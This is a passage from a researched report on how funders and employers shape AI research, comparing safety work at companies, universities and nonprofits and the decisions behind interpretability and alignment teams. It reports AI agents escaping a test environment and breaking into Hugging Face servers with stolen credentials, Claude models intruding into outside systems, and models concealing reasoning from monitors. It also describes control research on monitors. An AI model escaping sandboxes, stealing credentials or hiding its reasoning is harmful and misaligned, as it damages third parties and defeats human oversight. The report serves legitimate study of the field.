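The 49 percent measures ties to companies, not the share of research that companies paid for. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and a Microsoft grant counted even if the paper was about Facebook. But public records miss many payments. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, they found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

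The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more of these papers had a company tie. Editors with company ties also handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but this figure is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to let the journals name them.

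The ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. A company might prefer the first subject because it directs attention to users' choices, while the second is more likely to reveal harm from the product.

This does not prove that companies redirected anyone's research. The companies may have supported people who already studied misinformation, or these researchers may have needed company data more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart. They also did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies.

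### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

A company can influence a field without changing any scientist's mind. The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). In their model, scientists sincerely prefer different methods, some of which tend to give results that suit a company. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods. They can then do more research, and because universities reward productive scientists, their methods spread.

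Company funding can quickly change what a field publishes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 50 laboratories study why users share false headlines, and 50 study how a platform's algorithm spreads them. Each publishes two papers a year. A company then gives 20 of the headline laboratories enough money to publish four a year. The headline laboratories now produce 140 papers a year and the algorithm laboratories 100, so the share of papers about users rises from 50 to 58 percent.

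If universities fill the next generation of posts in proportion to publications, there will be 58 headline laboratories and 42 algorithm laboratories. If company grants stay the same, the share of papers about users will rise to 65 percent, and to 71 percent a generation later, without anyone falsifying a result or changing topic to please a funder.

For each scientist this is selection, but over time it has the same effect on the field as steering. It therefore matters less that Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not separate the two. They found that support is concentrated on a few prominent people, which fits the model, but companies could also be choosing the most able researchers.

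Funding from another source could correct this kind of bias, but disclosure would not, since every paper in the example is honest. If a public funder gave the same grants to 20 algorithm laboratories in the first year, each side would publish 140 papers. If the government instead stopped funding the whole subject, the company's choices would have more influence.

### Company money at AI conferences

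Companies directly fund a small share of AI research, despite the industry's dominance. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all papers, so governments had more opportunity than companies to influence topics through grants.

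These figures leave out a lot. Authors don't always acknowledge gifts of computing power or access to models, and the database didn't include papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Companies had also begun to release important work on their own websites.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
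| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The gap in citations is large, but it doesn't show that company money makes research better. Companies may fund researchers who are already prominent, and many people cite papers that introduce company software. Funding also explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and take this to mean that funding explains 13.3 percent of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent.

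They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded research 2 percent more than the average paper does. That difference is small, and the tendency to cite research from the same funding group was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers drew slightly more of their citations from the ten most-cited fields (77 percent, against 75 percent for publicly funded papers and 72 percent for unfunded papers), and publicly funded papers leaned more towards theory.

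### What academics can train and inspect

Computing costs can rule out an AI project even if a professor has a grant with no conditions. Suppose a large model takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and one specialised chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A laboratory with eight of these chips would need about 100 years. A national facility with 5,000 could finish in two months if it did nothing else. The laboratory could train a small model, which takes 10²¹ operations, in less than four days.

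An experiment usually takes more than one training run. To learn whether a certain kind of text makes a model less truthful, for example, a researcher has to train the model with and without that text, and preferably repeat both runs to rule out chance. Academics can do this with small models, but rarely with models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

They can study larger models that someone else has trained, within limits that depend on what the developer releases.

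| What the researcher has | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a company's model over the internet | Testing its answers | Examining its internal workings, or repeating a test after the company withdraws the model |
| A downloaded copy of the model | Examining its internal workings and training it further | Tracing its behaviour to training data that the developer keeps secret |
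| The model, its data and its training code | Looking for links between data and behaviour | Confirming them by retraining, if the model is large |
| A small model trained from scratch | Controlled experiments on causes | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |

Chesterman and Loy warn that many supposedly open models belong in the second row, because companies publish them without their training data. Researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which a company can restrict or withdraw at any time. Chesterman and Loy also cite research showing that participation in leading AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to specialised hardware. This may be partly because well-equipped universities also attract the strongest researchers.

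Several governments have responded by building shared computing facilities, such as Isambard-AI in Britain and the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States. These make larger experiments possible, but many researchers want time on the same machines. Someone has to choose between their projects, so academics again depend on a funder's view of their topic.

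### Whether scarcity helps

A shortage of computing power might improve academics' choice of problems. Those who can't afford to train large models may turn to theory, small models and methods that need less computing, which companies have less reason to study. Consistent with this, publicly funded papers lean towards theory, and Klinger and colleagues found more variety in AI research without company authors. Researchers in the Masakhane network, who build tools for African languages, have done valuable work in a neglected area by pooling modest resources.

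High computing costs may benefit society by keeping some professors from duplicating what companies already do. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, rivals crowd into the most lucrative problem. If one of two researchers could not afford to work on that problem, they would work on different problems, and society would gain.

The benefit of working on a neglected problem depends on the problem being both cheap to study and valuable. A mathematician can prove something about how neural networks learn without training a large one, and a method that halves the cost of training is useful to anyone who trains them. But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and the researcher may have no way to check. Some academics will also choose a cheap project only because they can finish it.

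Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging research and keeping reliable records of how people produced it. This would suit their budgets. But judging a company's claims about its largest models can require computing power and access that universities lack, and cheaper projects can't replace that work.

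## Safety research topics in AI companies, universities and nonprofits

*Safety research* is work meant to find or reduce harm from AI systems, including checking companies' claims about their models. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, do much of this research, alongside universities and nonprofits. If employers and funders influence what researchers study, the three sectors should concentrate on different problems. They do to some extent, but how much they appear to differ depends heavily on what each study counts as safety research.

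### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison. It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes work on making models more reliable before and after release.

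Many papers have authors from several institutions. Strauss and colleagues therefore used *fractional authorship*, which gives each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. First authors get no extra credit. If a paper has ten authors, four at OpenAI, one at MIT and five at institutions outside the study, OpenAI gets 0.4 of a paper, MIT gets 0.1, and the other half is not counted. This method reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693.

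| After adjustment for authorship | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share, as reported | 12% | 16% |
| Average citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities published more safety papers, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' output, about 17 percent. Anthropic could account for much of this difference. It had 62 papers after adjustment, and if all of them were about safety, the other four companies' share would be only about 13 percent.

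Companies' safety research concentrated on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Academics gave much more attention to ethics and bias, such as whether a model makes more mistakes about one racial group than another. There seems to be a similar gap in what companies disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

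Company safety research is more prominent when measured by influence than by volume. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six.

### Research on AI systems in use

Strauss and colleagues focused mainly on *post-deployment research*, the study of AI systems as people use them rather than in tests before release. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risks or settings. After adjusting for authorship, they found 217 academic papers and 67 company papers, or 6 percent of academic and 4 percent of company research on generative AI.

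| Subject of search | University papers | Company papers | Share also classified as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
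| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

By this measure, both sectors neglect these risks, and universities do only slightly better than companies. Another 26 company papers over five years would have closed the gap. Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much on false answers and coding errors, which directly affect how well their products work.

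Keyword searches are a crude way to find research on risk. A paper about using a language model to predict share prices mentions finance but may have nothing to do with harm. The last column of the table implies that only about two-fifths of the papers the searches found were safety research. The searches can also miss relevant papers. For example, the medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the searches might have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

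Whether the results show neglect also depends on what they are compared with. The 4 and 6 percent are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Roughly one in six safety papers concerned one of these subjects, judging from the table's figures.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides better evidence that researchers neglect deployed systems. Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and recorded the kind of evidence each used. Only 0.8 percent of safety papers drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8 percent of ethics papers, while 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated scores. These figures combine all sectors, so they show a gap across the field but not who is responsible for it.

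### How far to trust the comparison

Strauss and colleagues used a language model to identify safety papers and sort them into eight categories. Their paper names three different OpenAI models in different places and does not report how often the labels matched a human reader's. Some of the labels also favour the study's main conclusion. The study defines alignment as pre-deployment research, and the model put several papers on persuasion and flattery in that category, although both can harm people who use a chatbot.

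Silva also used a language model but tested it more thoroughly. A second model agreed with it 98 percent of the time on whether a paper was a candidate for the safety or ethics groups, but only 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper. When the two models disagreed on any label, a human reader sided with the first model in 96 of 131 cases. A language model can therefore classify papers reasonably well, but a difference of two percentage points between sectors could easily come from labelling errors.

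Some important papers are missing from the study by Strauss and colleagues. Their main database contained nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's. They also seem to have missed the citations to OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000, more than all the Anthropic papers in the study combined.

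Six American universities are also a poor sample of academia. Four of them had some of the narrowest ranges of research in the study by Klinger and colleagues, so less famous universities may study a wider range of risks. The data also exclude nonprofits and unpublished company research.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the lack of deployment research to commercial incentives and to "x-risk" ideology, by which they mean a focus on unlikely but catastrophic harms from future AI. In their view, companies have little reason to publicise problems with their products, and people who worry about existential risk look for danger in the model instead of in how people use it.

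The paper counts do not test either explanation. Commercial incentives alone would not explain why universities, which do not sell chatbots, study deployment risks almost as rarely as companies do. A shared lack of data might explain the academic share, since companies control the records of how people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues make this point and want companies to share the records with outside researchers. If companies did, and universities then studied deployed systems much more, lack of access would look like the main obstacle.

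The evidence that concern about existential risk influences the choice of safety research topics is also mixed. Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 conference papers on safety were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. However, researchers working on more general problems, such as alignment, may also be motivated by those dangers.

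### What AI companies had left out by 2024

Strauss and colleagues divided company research into finer categories, building partly on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The institute's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covered only technical work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, which excluded most research on ethics and bias.

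| Category | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the work is hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings in terms people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
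| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match its internal beliefs | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception or other bad behaviour in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
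| Controlling untrusted AI | Limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding. They found few or no papers in each area and saw little reason for companies to become more interested.

The prediction about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. By 2026, Anthropic was paying and mentoring outside researchers to work on them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Companies also began working on control, a topic on which they had published nothing by mid-2024. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a control team at Anthropic, a loss-of-control team at Google DeepMind, and an Anthropic paper that tests whether a monitor can catch AI agents committing sabotage.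 Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 classification, so it is unclear how much of the companies' current research these areas make up.

The count of 80 papers was incomplete. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024) that the count had missed about half of the interpretability team's output. One of the researchers replied that they had searched titles for certain words and looked for papers on company websites, and that neither search had found the missing papers. Conmy named five missing papers, which would raise interpretability's share from 24 to 28 percent without changing the order of the categories.

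The study also assigned papers from outside company websites to organizations based on their first author. Academics led most of the joint papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai examined, so this rule probably left out much of the work that companies did with universities.

### Newer counts

A more recent list gives a total for each company but does not divide the papers by topic. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project that monitored AI companies, collected their papers on risks from misalignment or misuse up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, extended the list to nine companies and through May 2026.

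| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 90 percent of the companies' safety papers, so "company safety research" mostly means research at these three. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai published none. Google DeepMind had almost twice as many papers as Anthropic in 2023 but fewer than half as many in 2025.

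The list leaves out model cards, which companies publish to describe a new model and its test results. The omission probably understates OpenAI's work most, since Arb Research observes that OpenAI's cards run to 60 pages and contain much of its public safety research.

Silva's conference data show what papers were about but not where the researchers worked. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 35 percent were about interpretability, 19 percent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 percent about alignment training. Two of the areas that companies had neglected by 2024 were also rare at the conferences, with 19 papers on multi-agent safety and three on model organisms.

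Silva is concerned that safety research ignores racism. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions normally assign work on social bias to ethics. But the low number is also consistent with a divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) scored 6,442 papers by whether they used the vocabulary of safety or ethics, and fewer than a tenth used both.

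Whether a study counts ethics research as safety research can change which sector seems to do more for safety. Strauss and colleagues included research on bias, which universities emphasise. Delaney and colleagues concentrated on large-scale accidents and misuse, and assessing universities on that basis would have left out one of their main specialities.

### How many people work in each sector

Nonprofits often publish reports or blog posts instead of conference papers, so staff numbers give a better idea of their work than paper counts do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The numbers for each organisation are guesses based on its website, LinkedIn and publications. Grouping the technical organisations by type gives approximate totals for each sector.

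| Type of organisation | Technical safety staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 260 | 43% |
| University groups | 130 | 22% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | 90 | 15% |
| Smaller companies | 75 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

On these figures, nonprofits have almost three times as many safety researchers as the four large companies, but the nonprofit total includes training programmes and shared offices, and the company total is probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the list. The list's author conceded that it leaves out company staff who work on safety only some of the time.

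A broader definition of safety research would reverse the order and put the companies far ahead. It would include what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour during training. This work makes models both safer and more useful. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on it. Most of them are on the teams that prepare companies' models for release.

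Arb Research estimates that, even by a generous count, safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five leading AI companies. The newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### What nonprofits study

Independent evaluation is one of the nonprofits' largest specialities. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had about 50 staff between them in the 2025 estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had about 50 more on technical work. Companies also test their own models, but outside evaluators have less to gain from a favourable result. They still depend on companies for early or privileged access to models.

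Redwood Research, a nonprofit with about ten staff, works mainly on control. Its researchers study how a developer could get useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. For example, a less capable but more trustworthy model could check the first model's output. Delaney and colleagues had noticed academics and nonprofits working on this problem before any of the three companies published on it.

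Far fewer people work on theory. *Agent foundations* is the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, had about ten people working on it until 2024. In the 2025 list, that programme is marked as closed and the institute has five people in advocacy. Eight people remained in agent foundations at three smaller groups, and four worked on other theory at the Alignment Research Center. Silva counted 37 papers on agent foundations at the conferences in six years.

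Forecasting is even harder to find in academic publications. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had about 20 people working on forecasting, according to the list of non-technical organisations. Silva found only six papers on strategy and forecasting among the 69,290. A study based only on conferences would miss most of this work.

Other nonprofits choose questions that governments face. One is GovAI, a policy research organisation with about 40 staff. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its researchers studied what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, which AI capabilities would increase biological risks, and why American companies were building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. They also advised AI companies that were writing safety policies.

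Research on people is difficult for nonprofits. A study of whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it needs volunteers and usually an ethics review. Universities have committees for this, but experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the lack of formal review holds back such work in nonprofits and companies, especially when the risks are high. Companies have the best data on how people use their systems, so universities are often best placed to run a study but lack the information it needs. Silva found that only about 1 percent of safety papers used data from participants, which is consistent with this difficulty.

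### How the sectors influence one another

Companies also help decide what some outside researchers study. An Anthropic programme funds and mentors researchers for four months on subjects including interpretability, control and model organisms, according to the Future of Life Institute. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also mentor participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent alignment research.

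A paper from a mentorship programme may count as nonprofit research even though a company employee suggested the problem. This would make the sectors look more independent of each other than they are. It is unclear whether the mentors steer researchers towards these problems or mostly attract researchers who are already interested in them.

The sectors seem to write fewer papers together than these connections suggest. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the companies and universities they studied. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, also found that the leading companies were insular. Universities were at the centre of the network, and a small group of people who had several affiliations or had moved between universities and companies connected much of the rest.

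### Topics by sector

The table combines these sources. "Quantitative" evidence is a count of papers or a rough estimate of staff, and "anecdotal" evidence is a named team or project. "Missing" means the studies above give no separate evidence for that sector, though people there may still work on the topic.

| Topic | Frontier companies | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | A main focus (quantitative) | Less influential than company work (quantitative) | FAR.AI (anecdotal) |
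| Testing and evaluation | A main focus (quantitative) | Less influential than company work (quantitative) | METR and Apollo Research, about 50 staff (quantitative) |
| Ethics and bias | Little attention (quantitative) | Much more attention (quantitative) | Missing |
| Selected deployment risks | 4% of generative AI papers (quantitative) | 6% of generative AI papers (quantitative) | Missing |
| Interpretability | 24% of safety papers, 2022–24 (quantitative) | Two specialist groups, about 17 staff (quantitative) | Transluce and Timaeus, about 23 staff (quantitative) |
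| Control | No papers by mid-2024 (quantitative), teams by 2025 (anecdotal) | Missing | Redwood Research, about 10 staff (quantitative) |
| Multi-agent safety | No papers by mid-2024 (quantitative) | Vincent Conitzer's group, about 8 staff (quantitative) | Cooperative AI Foundation (anecdotal) |
| Theory | Missing | Missing | About 12 staff (quantitative) |
| Forecasting | Missing | Missing | Epoch AI, about 20 staff (quantitative) |

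The evidence is good enough to show that companies and universities differ in how much attention they give to ethics and bias. The evidence on nonprofits is much weaker, because a staff estimate shows that a group exists but not how much it produces. The table also can't show whether the combined effort matches what society needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list, includes assessing AI's downstream effects and the risk of losing control of it. Silva's counts suggest that both topics had received little attention at the main conferences by the end of 2025.

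### Interpretability in all three sectors

Researchers in all three sectors study interpretability, which means examining what happens inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. A researcher might look for the part that becomes active when the model gives a false answer, then change that part to see whether the answer changes.

Delaney and colleagues thought the subject suited universities particularly well, because academics can improve the methods without the largest models and publish the results easily. The number of conference papers fits this view, although Silva's figures don't show how many came from universities. Academic groups that specialize in the subject include those of David Bau and Max Tegmark.

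According to one list of organisations, two nonprofits, Transluce and Timaeus, had about 15 and eight staff in 2025. Goodfire, a start-up, had about 29, almost as many as the list gives for Google DeepMind's whole safety staff. The list puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability because it allows only one category per organisation. Arb Research names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is called interpretability, so adding up staff by category would greatly exaggerate the amount of work on interpretability.

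In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". The company's researchers published a method for tracing the internal steps between a model's input and its output, and then released the software for others to use. Some experts on the Future of Life Institute's review panel doubt that such work is enough, because finding a problem does not prevent it.

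In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and gave them lower priority. That December, the team announced that it would move away from trying to reverse-engineer entire networks and concentrate on methods that proved useful on practical test problems, such as getting a model to reveal a goal that researchers had trained it to hide.

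This change would not show up in a count of papers by topic, because the team's papers would fall under interpretability both before and after it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose different methods within the same topic.

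## Who decides on safety research inside AI companies

Counts of papers and staff show what safety teams work on, but not who chose the work. Managers at a frontier AI company have formal authority over all four decisions about research, just as managers at a battery company do. The researchers' real authority varies by company and by decision.

### From proposal to publication

AI companies decide in broad terms what their safety teams study. On its *Alignment* team page, Anthropic describes the team's job as understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The team also works on the "ideal persona" for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, so part of its research is product design.

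Much of the other research is a response to unforeseen events. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic's safety researchers spent time finding out why.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with company staff, quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who said he saw many people working on safety there in 2025. He said they focused mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, rather than theoretical risks such as models that seek power.

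A company can also change its research agenda by bringing in people who already have a different one. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the interpretability start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and during them OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata. Hiring such a researcher would change what the company studies without requiring any individual researcher to switch topics.

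Some research projects need far more computing power than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways to train a model out of faults such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, so 500 runs would take 250 chip-hours. Training a large model on 5,000 chips for two months takes about 7 million chip-hours. A safety team can probably do the 500 short runs without asking anyone senior, but training the large model would compete with the company's next product for chips.

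In that experiment, the agents also took over one of the four decisions, the choice of methods, while people chose the ten faults and the tests for them. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. If safety teams work this way, researchers will have less say over methods and more reason to choose faults that already have a good test. Faults that nobody knows how to measure could get even less attention.

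Publication rules differ between companies. A senior Anthropic researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. Anthropic's interpretability team also posts small results that it is unlikely to turn into papers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a widely read Anthropic essay, began as an internal document and was published about a month later. Its title shows that staff can publicly contradict the idea that their employer has alignment under control.

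The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to obtain there over the years.

### How Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by separating them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had spent the past year moving towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.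 It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers monitor models largely by reading their output, including their written reasoning, and this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity could make up for some of the loss.

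The security incidents gave the team another reason, because explaining them often depended on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Alignment training also "often generalizes poorly", so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Interpretability might help predict when this will happen.

Lindsey says "we" made the change, which suggests that the team had authority over it. But the reasons mostly come from the company's situation, including its newest model, its security incidents and its training methods. Managers may not have needed to order the change. When a company's models break into other people's servers, the researchers who can explain it will get urgent requests from colleagues and can put off a project that might take ten years.

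Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to practical problems a year earlier. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team would choose problems it was especially well placed to solve. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described the decision as a change in how "my team" was thinking. One influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

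Two teams with different managers moved in the same direction, and one learned from the other's results, like the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw analogy. This suggests that the scientific case was at least part of the reason for the change. But both employers sell AI models, so commercial pressure could have pushed both teams the same way.

Some in the industry disagreed, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which draws on OpenAI's research into simpler networks, defends the older goal of full understanding. It argues that full understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on inside a model, and that researchers have been finding simpler and more accurate explanations of how parts of networks work. Working for a company with products therefore doesn't force researchers to give up the long-term programme.

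It would be more useful to know what happened to anyone at Anthropic who still preferred that programme. If they could keep spending their time and computing power on it, the team's new priorities were closer to advice than direction. If they had to switch or leave, they were being directed, whether by colleagues or managers.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

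The promise was less generous than it sounded. If the computing power secured by then came to 100 units, the team would get 20, or 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, the team's share of each year's use would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent, then 1 percent, then less than half a percent, even if OpenAI kept its word.

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving the computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

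OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the members' work more closely with its other research. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The reorganisation was not necessarily a setback, because spreading safety researchers across a company can give them more influence on products. But it also removed the team that could have complained about the missing computing power.

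The accounts of the shortage come from a departing leader and anonymous sources, who may have had other disagreements with the company. Apart from resources, the team seems to have had plenty of freedom. Its leaders chose ambitious problems, and a former employee said it was mostly free to publish. In December 2023, the team released a study of whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one.

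A public promise from the company's leaders did not secure the resources, which fits the assumption that firms can't make a binding commitment to leave scientists alone. Leike responded by joining Anthropic, where he continued similar work. Less well-known researchers would find it harder to take their agenda to a competitor.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The second case at OpenAI was about information, not computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

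The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), early reports suggested that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

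OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

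The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter published on October 8 and in their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

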